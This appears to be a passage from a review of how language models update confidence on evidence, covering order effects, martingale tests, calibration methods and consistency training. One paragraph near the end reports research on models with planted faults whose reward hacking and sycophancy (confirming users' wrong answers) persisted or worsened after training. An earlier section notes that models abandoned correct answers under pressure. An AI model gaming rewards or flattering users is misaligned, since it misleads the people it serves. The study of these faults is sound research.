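Uncertain evidence raises a subtler problem. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for experiences that make a statement E more or less probable without settling it. If an experience changes the probability of E to q, the new probability of the claim is

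q × P(C | E) + (1 − q) × P(C | not E)

Let E be the statement that a faded letter gives the date 1869. Suppose the probability that the canal opened in 1869 is 0.9 if E is true and 0.4 if E is false. After seeing one photograph of the letter, the model assigns E a probability of 80%, so its confidence that the canal opened in 1869 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%. After a second photograph, it assigns E a probability of 60%, so its confidence falls to 70%. If the photographs come in the opposite order and each leads to the same probability of E as before, the model's final confidence is 80%.

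In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed describing an experience by how much it changes the probability of E, instead of by the resulting probability. If E starts at 50%, its odds are 1. The first photograph multiplies the odds by 4, which raises them to 4, and the second multiplies them by 3/8, which lowers them to 1.5. In the opposite order, the odds go from 1 to 3/8 and then to 1.5, so E ends at 60% and the claim at 70% either way.

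Marc Lange argued in 2000 that the original conflict is not a defect in Jeffrey's rule. Seeing a photograph that lowers the probability of E from 80% to 60% is a different experience from seeing one that raises it from 50% to 60%, so swapping the two probabilities doesn't swap the two experiences. Carl Wagner proved in 2002 that the order makes no difference if each experience multiplies the odds by the same factor in both orders. A tester can meet this condition by giving the model clear text reports, each with a stated reliability, instead of blurred images.

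### Primacy and recency in people

People often form different beliefs when they read the same evidence in a different order. Primacy is giving too much weight to early evidence, and recency is giving too much to late evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites an experiment by Schreiner and colleagues in which people gave disproportionate weight to the most recent outcome.

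The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn explained when to expect each effect with their belief-adjustment model of 1992. The formula for updating is

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the strength of belief after k items, from 0 to 1, s(xₖ) is the person's rating of item k, and R is a reference point. When people judge whether an item is evidence for or against a claim, R is 0 and the ratings run from −1 to 1.

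The weight wₖ is α × Sₖ₋₁ for an item against the claim and β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) for an item in its favor, where Sₖ₋₁ is the current belief and α and β measure how sensitive the person is to each kind of item. The weight is therefore larger when an item contradicts a strong belief or supports a weak one.

Suppose α and β are both 1, the belief starts at 0.5, and the person rates one item +0.5 and another −0.5.

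| Order | After the first item | After both |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting item first | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| Opposing item first | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 |

In both cases the final confidence leans toward the last item, which is a recency effect. A Bayesian reasoner who considered the items equally strong would end at 0.5. If both items support the claim, the model predicts no order effect, because each item closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to 1, so the final confidence is the same in either order.

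This describes people who judge after each item. People who judge only at the end of a short, simple series tend to form an impression from the first items and then adjust it once for all the rest, which produces primacy. If the items are complex, people tend to work through them one by one even when they judge only at the end, which again produces recency.

The model was built for people, but it also suggests how to test language models. A tester should ask for confidence at the same points in both orders, because asking after each item may change the result and also adds the language model's earlier confidence ratings to the conversation. The evidence should include conflicting items, because the test may be too easy if every item supports the same conclusion.

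Signed drift also needs a fixed order of subtraction. If software picks the two orders of evidence at random, the mean signed drift is zero by symmetry, however sensitive the model is to order. The tester can instead subtract the confidence when the supporting item comes first from the confidence when it comes last. A positive average then indicates a recency effect, and a negative average indicates a primacy effect.

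### Moving one result through a list

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis and short summaries of related experiments, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. The hypotheses were about how drugs affect genes, which genes cancer cells need, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits.

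To test the effect of order, they placed one compelling, supportive summary at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten. The other nine were neutral and always came in the same order. They did this for 256 hypotheses in each of the three fields. They measured belief in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so an increase of one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26.

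The table shows the belief when the summary comes first minus the average belief across the three later positions. The last column converts this difference into percentage points for a belief that starts at 50%.

| Model | Difference in decibans | 95% interval | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | +4.0 |
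| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | +1.2 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | −1.6 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | −1.6 |

Ibis0 is a set of models that Igoe and colleagues trained from Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities. The classifier version outputs a probability directly instead of stating one in text. It had the most accurate probabilities of all the models and the largest order effect, so accuracy on average doesn't guarantee consistency.

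The effects are small for the other models, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the interval is narrow enough to count as evidence of stability. On average, every model's stated confidence rose after supporting results and fell after contradicting ones, so the small effects aren't due to stated confidence that never changes.

Reasoning shifted the balance toward later positions by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and 0.45 in Ibis0, although the interval for Qwen3 only just excludes zero. The shift reduced primacy in Qwen3 and turned a slight primacy effect into a slight recency effect in Ibis0.

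The small numbers may understate the effect of order for two reasons. First, averaging the later positions can hide an effect at the end of the list. For Ibis0 without reasoning, the summary was as persuasive in last place as in first, so comparing only those two positions would have shown no effect. Second, the neutral summaries make this an easy test if models, like people, are most sensitive to order when the evidence conflicts.

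Igoe and colleagues did test conflicting evidence, but for a different purpose. They paired a supporting result with an invented one of the same size in the opposite direction, and checked whether the pair's effect in log-odds equaled the sum of the separate effects. This resembles the earlier relation in which the handbook has the same effect with or without the letter. The discrepancy was 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning, which is a factor of 5.7 in Qwen3's odds.

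Some discrepancy may be reasonable, because two contradictory results from nearly identical experiments could make a reader distrust both. An order effect has no such justification, but the researchers averaged over the two orders to cancel it out and didn't report its size.

### The same 20 points in different orders

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, studied language models as surrogates, which stand in for a function that is expensive to measure, such as the result of a chemical experiment. The model is given some measured points and predicts the values between them. A program then uses the predictions and the model's confidence in them to choose what to measure next.

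They revealed 20 points on a curve one at a time and, after each point, had the model predict the curve at 41 places. They presented the same points in three orders: most informative first, least informative first, and random. They tested each order on 60 curves, ten from each of six families. For comparison, they gave the same sequences to a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve with a band of uncertainty around it. Its result after all 20 points doesn't depend on their order.

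After the language model had received all 20 points, its result still depended on their order. Its confidence fell at first and then recovered, and it reached its minimum earlier when the most informative points came first.

Only the difference at the end is a clear violation. Halfway through, the model has seen different points in each order, so even a perfect reasoner's confidence could be lowest at different times. Lei and Cooper contrast the dip with the Gaussian process, whose uncertainty only shrinks as points arrive. But their Gaussian process had fixed settings, so its uncertainty depended on where the points were, not on their values. A reasoner who is also unsure what kind of curve it is can rightly become less confident after a surprising value.

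Lei and Cooper measured confidence using token probabilities, so their experiment doesn't show how stated confidence would behave. They also had the model answer without reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive to order, since reasoning reduced the primacy effect in Qwen3.

In realistic settings, changing the order often changes the evidence too. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated the case of a child with sudden psychiatric symptoms, with language models playing the doctors. They tried six orders of visits to a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist, and scored how strongly a pediatrician believed that an infection was the cause. The order made a significant difference, and rheumatologists had the most influence when the child saw them early. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because lab results appeared only after a doctor had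 ordered the test, so a different order of visits could give the pediatrician different results to read.

A summary of a conversation can also rearrange its evidence, so a tester who gathers clues into one message should keep them in their original order. Developers can also penalize order sensitivity during training, as Huang and colleagues did, reducing their measure of it from 0.0426 to 0.0359.

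### Changing the order of the questions

A model's confidence can depend on the order of the questions even when the evidence does not change. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated how likely each person was to be the doctor, both before and after being told that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, either before or after the other questions.

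All 210 of Claude's final estimates were 100% when the question about percentages came first, and the median was 95% when it came last. On a scale where 0 means no difference between the two orders and 1 means no overlap, the effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people in an earlier study with the same design.

This probably happened because the models almost always said that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If no nurses do, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, and 100% is the only consistent answer. Answering the question about nurses first gave Claude a premise to reason from, much as extra time to think might have. In the other order, Claude's answer of 95% contradicted what it said later in the same conversation. Asking about nurses first therefore made Claude more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate, since 0% is a suspiciously exact estimate.

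Moore and colleagues saw a similar effect in their simulated case. The infection came up earlier as a diagnosis when they asked the pediatrician for ten possible diagnoses before asking what it thought of the infection. They also changed the wording of the request, so order may not fully explain the effect.

Asking each question in a separate conversation prevents such effects. Lei and Cooper found that when a model gave all its predictions in one reply, they were more consistent with each other but matched the data less well, because each prediction could build on the ones before it. A tester who has to ask several questions in one conversation should ask them in the same order in both runs.

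### The martingale test

Reordering tests what a model does with evidence it has already received. A related test concerns evidence that it has yet to receive. A sequence of probabilities is a martingale if the current value always equals the expected next value:

expected later confidence = current confidence

As an earlier section explained, a reasoner who expects to become more confident should already be more confident now.

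The handbook prints 1869 with probability 0.9 if that date is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, so a model that is 80% confident in 1869 should assign a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 to seeing it there. If the handbook prints 1869, the model's confidence should rise to 92.3%. If the handbook prints another date, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7, and the model's confidence should fall to 36.4%. The probability-weighted average of the two is 0.78 × 92.3% + 0.22 × 36.4% = 80%, the same as the starting confidence.

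A tester can check this with three runs: one without the handbook, one in which the handbook gives 1869, and one in which it gives another date. The prompts must state how reliable the handbook is so that the tester knows how to weight the last two runs.

This test can catch a model that passes every reordering test. Suppose a model counts each piece of evidence twice, squaring every likelihood ratio. It still reaches the same confidence whatever the order, because the squared ratios have the same product in any order. But its confidence rises to 97.3% if the handbook gives 1869 and falls to 7.5% if it doesn't. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these average 77.6% instead of 80%.

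Exchangeability implies the martingale property but isn't implied by it, so a model can pass a test of the martingale property and still be sensitive to order. A model that always states 90% confidence passes both that test and a test of order sensitivity.

Falck and colleagues applied the idea to data that a model generates itself. They showed models a series of outcomes, such as coin flips, and had the models continue it. If a model gives heads a 30% chance on the next flip, it should also give heads a 30% chance, on average, many flips later. The model generated the flips in between, so they add no information about the coin.

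After 50 real outcomes and 25 invented ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations became more common with 100 invented outcomes. Models also violated the property on bell-shaped data, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it on short descriptions of patients.

Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. They acknowledge that long sequences are a harsh test of this, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one within 100 steps. The violations in shorter sequences are therefore stronger evidence, though the models are now old.

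Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift.

Part of the drift may come from the unusual request to answer repeatedly. On one set of common-sense questions, accuracy was 78% when the model answered normally, 50% when it answered repeatedly, and 78% again with the five sample answers in the prompt. The sample answers reduced the drift, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.20, so reducing drift doesn't necessarily improve calibration.

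### What noise does to the martingale test

These two studies used token probabilities or generated outcomes. With confidence that a tester reads from text, noise can make a perfect reasoner fail. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show this for the Martingale score, the slope described earlier of changes in belief against starting beliefs. A starting belief that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a fall, and one that is too low by a rise. For a perfect reasoner, the expected slope is

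−(noise variance) / (variance of the true beliefs + noise variance)

If the model's underlying confidence has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 7, regressing the change in confidence on the starting confidence gives a slope of −49 / (400 + 49) = −0.11, although it should be zero. The model then appears to overreact to new evidence. A tester can avoid this by measuring the starting confidence twice, using one measurement to predict the change and the other to calculate it.

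This correction strengthens the earlier result from He and colleagues, who found positive scores in 51 of 54 setups where a model reasoned step by step. Independent noise lowers the score, so it can't explain the positive scores. The average score was 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for debates about values. These averages apply to each step of reasoning, so the effect can build up. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the score.

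Akke and colleagues found the opposite when new data arrived. Five models chose experiments in chemistry and biology, saw the results and chose again. The slopes were negative even after the correction for noise, which means the models overreacted to the results.

A second measure gave the same result. For a Bayesian reasoner, the expected squared change in a probability p equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), which measures uncertainty. In the handbook example, both are 0.054. For the model that counts everything twice, the squared change is 0.139 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.124, so its confidence moves more than the fall in its uncertainty justifies. The models that chose experiments also showed this excess movement.

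The two findings are compatible because He and colleagues measured what happens when a model thinks further about the evidence it already has, while Akke and colleagues measured what happens when it gets new results. However, both studies relied largely on another language model to estimate the beliefs.

Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each update in the models' stated probabilities with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Every model they tested overreacted. Qwen3 without reasoning was the worst, with updates about eight times as large as the outcomes justified.

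## Using the relations to correct a model's confidence

When a model states different confidences for the same claim and evidence, a developer can use the disagreement to correct its confidence. The simplest way is to average the stated confidences, which doesn't change the model. A developer can also add a small second model that computes a better confidence from the first model's internal activity, or train the first model to satisfy the relations.

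### Averaging over variants

Suppose the right probability that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, given what the model knows, is 60%. The model states 90%, 80%, 80% and 70% for four wordings of the question, so the mean is 80%. For any set of confidences cᵢ with mean m, and a right probability r,

average of (cᵢ − r)² = (m − r)² + average of (cᵢ − m)²

This extends the squared-error bound for two runs. In the example, a user who picks one of the wordings at random gets an average squared error of 0.045, and a user who takes the mean gets 0.040. Averaging removes the 0.005 due to the spread but leaves the 20-point bias that the wordings share.

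The possible gain in Brier score from averaging a model's confidence over equivalent prompts is often small. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models about 100 trivia questions, then used equivalent prompts to request confidence in the same answers. The stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. If two confidences always differed by 0.084, replacing both with their mean would improve the average Brier score by only 0.084²/4 = 0.0018. Programs that act on whether confidence exceeds a threshold have more to gain, because the new prompts moved the confidence in 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

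Averaging makes confidence independent of the user's wording only if the system averages over the same set of wordings every time. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that instead writes a related question for each question it receives and adjusts the two forecasts until they agree. If a question gets 50% and its paraphrase gets 60%, the corrected forecast is about 55%. But if another user asks the paraphrase, the program writes a new paraphrase of it. If the new one gets 70%, the corrected forecast is about 65%, so the two users still get answers 10 points apart.

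*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) also applies averaging to models that control robots. The robot follows the original instruction, such as "grab the mug", and rewordings of it only provide additional confidence scores for the average.

### Counting how often the variants agree

If a model gives answers without stating its confidence, a developer can still estimate that confidence by counting how many variants lead to the same answer. *Just rephrase it!* (2024) did this with reworded multiple-choice questions and reported large improvements in calibration.

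*Perceived Confidence Scoring for Data Annotation with Zero-Shot LLMs* (Salimian, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar score from three metamorphic relations, for tasks such as labeling a news article as biased or unbiased. A language model rewrites the article three times, once by switching between active and passive voice, once by adding a double negation, and once by replacing words with synonyms. Another model then labels the original and the three rewrites. If three of the four labels are "biased", the perceived confidence in that label is 75%.

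The method can also combine several models and give some models or rewrites more weight than others. A search algorithm chooses the weights and a threshold for each label to maximize accuracy on texts with known labels. If no label passes its threshold, the method uses the majority label for the original text.

Compared with labeling only the original text, the method raised accuracy by an average of 5.0% for Llama 3 8B, 10.5% for Mistral 7B and 9.4% for Gemma 2 9B. With all three models together, it beat a majority vote by 7.75%. These are relative gains, so a rise from 0.62 to 0.68 counts as 9.7%.

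| Task | Majority vote on the original text | Rewrites added, equal weights | Rewrites added, tuned weights and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Real or fake news (Gossipcop) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Biased or unbiased news | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Real or fake news (Politifact) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Adding the rewrites raised average accuracy by one percentage point, and tuning on labeled texts added another 4.5. Most of the gain therefore came from the labels, which metamorphic testing is meant to work without.

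The double-negation relation is also doubtful because it may not preserve meaning. Llama's accuracy on sentiment fell from 0.64 to 0.43 when it was given only the texts with double negations. In one of the paper's examples, "strongly criticized" becomes "didn't weakly criticize", which would also be true of someone who didn't criticize at all. A different label for such a rewrite may reflect the change in meaning rather than doubt about the original.

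Salimian and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so we don't know whether labels with a score of 75% are right 75% of the time. Agreement also can't reveal an error the model makes every time. When Meyer and colleagues sampled three more answers to each trivia question, all three supported the original answer in six of the 17 cases where it was wrong. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than this agreement did, with an AUROC of about 0.95 compared with 0.78.

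### A calibrator that follows the conversation

A developer can remove a bias that all variants share only if they know how often the model is right. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, use this information to train an added calibrator, MTCal. They evaluate it with ECE@T, the expected calibration error of the model's answers on turn T alone.

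Measuring each turn separately matters because underconfidence on one turn can cancel overconfidence on another. Suppose a model gives every answer 70% confidence, and is right 90% of the time on the first turn and 50% of the time on the second. If both turns have the same number of answers, overall accuracy is 70% and the pooled calibration error is zero, but ECE@1 and ECE@2 are both 20 points.

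The researchers asked three open-weight models factual questions and replied to each answer with a randomly chosen persuasive message, repeating this until the model changed its answer. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

| Confidence signal | First answer | After one persuasive message |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 22.0 | 41.7 |
| P(True) | 22.9 | 32.5 |
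| Sequence likelihood | 6.4 | 26.4 |
| Calibrator trained on all turns pooled | 6.6 | 21.3 |
| MTCal | 5.0 | 2.3 |

The error in stated confidence rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. Many models gave up correct answers under pressure, and their confidence didn't fall enough to match the loss of accuracy. This rise in error doesn't measure drift, because the second answer may differ from the first.

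Zhang and colleagues train MTCal in three steps:

1. For each turn, they sort the model's answers into bins by sequence likelihood.
2. They calculate the share of correct answers in each bin. This share becomes the target for every answer in the bin. If 30% of the second-turn answers with a likelihood between 0.8 and 0.9 are right, the target for all of them is 0.3.
3. They train a two-layer probe to output the target from the model's internal activity. The language model itself doesn't change.

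MTCal uses these targets because ECE depends on sorting answers into bins, which rules out the usual gradient-based training. But a right answer and a wrong answer in the same bin have the same target, so training does little to teach the probe to tell them apart. Consistent with this, on TriviaQA MTCal cut the second-turn calibration error of Llama's sequence likelihood by more than 90%, but improved the Brier score over all turns only from 0.222 to 0.200.

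A probe trained on TriviaQA also worked well on two other question sets. These tests changed the questions but not the kind of pressure, and a calibrator can learn that answers following a persuasive message are often wrong. With users who object mainly to wrong answers, or who supply good evidence, accuracy after an objection would differ and the probe might need retraining.

MTCal corrects an internal score but does not change the confidence the model states. A response can still state 90% confidence while the probe outputs 30%. A developer could display the probe's number instead, but this requires access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

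*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to make a model's stated confidence match its internal estimate of its accuracy. It finds that the two correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activity, so one can change with almost no effect on the other. The method reads the internal estimate, then shifts the activity along the stated-confidence direction until the stated confidence matches. This greatly reduced the calibration error of stated confidence.

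Zhang and colleagues also use MTCal to influence the model's answers, with a method called ConfChat. At each step, ConfChat scores the most likely next tokens by a mix of their probability and the probe's confidence. From the second turn on, it also considers the tokens it scored on the first turn. ConfChat kept accuracy fairly steady when the user tried to persuade the model. But favoring the first answer could make the model resist a user who is right, so ConfChat needs a sensitivity test in which the user supplies real evidence.

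### Training a model on the relations

Latent Quotient Evidence Training, or LQET, changes the model itself. Huang and colleagues developed it to reduce double counting. Their invented cases look like this one:

- The question is whether a valve is open, and the starting probability is 65%.
- Ava has made 8 correct and 2 incorrect measurements in the past. She makes a new measurement and reports that the valve is open.
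- Cleo reads Ava's report, measures nothing and repeats that the valve is open.

LQET groups conversations by the distinct observations they contain. Cleo's report is a relay, meaning it passes on an observation without adding a new one, so the conversations with and without it belong to the same group. The name comes from the mathematical term "quotient", the result of treating all members of a group as one object.

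Every conversation in a group has the same correct probability, which a program can calculate exactly. Before a source's record is considered, its reliability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After c correct and w incorrect measurements, the probability that the next one is correct is therefore (c + 1) / (c + w + 2). For Ava this is 9/12 = 0.75, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. It raises the odds from 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86 to 5.57.

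| What follows Ava's report | Correct probability that the valve is open |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% |
| Cleo repeats Ava's report | 84.8% |
| Ava measures again and finds it open | 93.3% |
| Ben, with 5 correct and 1 incorrect measurements, finds it open | 94.4% |

Ben's record also gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Ava's second measurement has a slightly lower ratio, 2.5, because both of her measurements are weaker evidence if she is less reliable than her record suggests.

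Huang and colleagues make 14 versions of each case and train the model with four losses, which are penalties that training is meant to reduce. Let z be the model's log-odds for "yes" and t the exact log-odds.

| Loss | What it penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A gap between the model's probability and the exact one, on seven of the versions | 1 |
| Invariance | Any change in z when the conversation gains only relays, a copy or an irrelevant observation | 4 |
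| Update | A change in z after new evidence that differs from the exact change | 2 |
| Order | Any change in z when two new observations swap places | 1 |

For new evidence that arrives after some relays, the update loss penalizes

[z(relays and new evidence) − z(relays)] − [t(new evidence) − t(no new evidence)]

This is the same relation as in the earlier example, where a handbook should have the same effect with or without a letter, but here the size of the effect is also known. The loss also penalizes a model that satisfies the invariance and order losses by never changing its answer.

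The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, three times each on 4,000 cases and compared them with copies trained with the task loss alone. All figures are in log-odds.

| Measure | Qwen, task loss only | Qwen, LQET | Phi, task loss only | Phi, LQET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Error in updates on new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

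Drift fell by 91% for Qwen and 89% for Phi. A drift of 1.01 moves a probability from 80% to 92%, while a drift of 0.09 moves it only to 81%. The error on new evidence fell by 41% for Qwen and 44% for Phi.

A model could reduce its drift by responding less to every report. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues compared two reports with the same author and the same result, one a copy and the other a new measurement. They fitted a line to see how much of the correct difference between the two appeared in the model's answers. The slope, which should be 1, rose from 0.03 to 0.78 for Qwen and from 0.07 to 0.77 for Phi, so the models had learned to distinguish copies from new evidence. When a single new observation directly followed the first report, the error was about the same with both kinds of training. The improvement on new evidence therefore came from observations that arrived after relays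 or other new observations.

The comparison favors LQET, though, because none of the seven versions in the task loss contains a relay, so the comparison models were never trained on copies. The experiment can't rule out that training on the exact answer for every version would have worked as well as the special losses. A smaller test on Qwen does show that the invariance loss isn't enough by itself. The update error was 0.59 with only the task and invariance losses, and it fell to 0.41 when the researchers added the update loss and the versions it requires.

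The improvement was also uneven. On chains of relays longer than those in training, Qwen's update error fell from 0.54 to 0.05. On starting probabilities and source records that it hadn't seen in training, the error fell only from 0.98 to 0.87, and the model's probabilities became slightly less accurate overall. LQET seems to have taught the models which reports to count much better than it taught them how much weight to give each one.

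Huang and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop in which a confident model leads people to repeat its conclusion back to it. They used a formula, not real people, to set the number of repetitions. After three rounds without new evidence, LQET had reduced Qwen's drift from 1.33 to 0.38 and Phi's from 1.10 to 0.10.

It is unclear how far these results apply to real conversations. Every prompt correctly stated which reports were copies, whereas a user who pastes in three news articles rarely knows this. The questions were synthetic and had two possible answers, and both models have only about 4 billion parameters. The score also came from a forced choice, calculated from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. The prompt asked for a probability, but the researchers never had the models write one, so the experiment doesn't show that stated confidence improved.

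Other relations can serve as training goals. Kim and colleagues train a model to make its predictions for the near future match those for the more distant future. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a small enough loss makes the model's beliefs approximately a martingale.

### When the test becomes the training goal

Once a developer trains a model on a relation, passing a test of that relation is weaker evidence about the model. Paleka and colleagues found that among forecasting systems nobody had tuned for consistency, the more consistent ones also tended to forecast better. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was as high as 0.92. But when they used their program to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent, the forecasts improved on the checks that the program enforced, and not reliably on other checks or in accuracy.

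Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency could "Goodhart" it, a reference to Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A model that answers 50% to every question would pass their checks for paraphrases, negations and expected evidence. Averaging has a milder form of the same problem, because a system that averages over the tester's wordings has zero drift between them by construction.

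Training a model to state the same confidence in the source and follow-up cases can make its confidence less accurate, depending on which value it is trained to match. Suppose the right probability is 70%, and the model states 95% in the source case and 80% in the follow-up case. If the developer trains it to repeat its source answer, both numbers become 95%, and the average squared error rises from 0.036 to 0.063. Moving both numbers to their mean, 87.5%, would have reduced the error to 0.031.

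*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found a similar effect on behavior. Africa and Mani gave models specific faults and applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. The training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how work is scored) in 63% of runs. It reduced sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer) in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse.

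Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is brittle, so training a model to be consistent tends to remove it, while sycophancy is stable enough for the same training to reinforce it. The models in question were already sycophantic, and the average effect was near zero in the instruction-tuned Llama models. Overconfidence that stays the same across wordings would also be a stable fault, though the study didn't measure confidence. They recommend testing a model for faults again after such training.

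Improving a model on one relation may make it worse on another. Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, trained four neural networks to predict the state of a power grid, adding altered descriptions of the same grid to the training data. The median discrepancy between predictions for equivalent descriptions fell for all four networks, but results on some individual relations got worse, one by 29%. They conclude that a pass after such training is evidence about the tested model and inputs, and doesn't certify that the property holds in general.

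A developer can keep the test useful by leaving some relations out of the training. LQET's main results don't meet this standard because, although the test cases were new, LQET trains for stability under relays and correct updates on new evidence, the same properties those cases test. The exact probabilities provide a separate check on accuracy, but nobody can calculate them for a question like the date of the canal.

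A tester could use the earlier relation between a claim and its opposite on a model trained with LQET, because none of the four losses compares the probability that the valve is open with the probability that it is closed. The tester could also insert a placebo turn, or have a user express doubt after a note saying that the software expresses doubt whatever the answer is.
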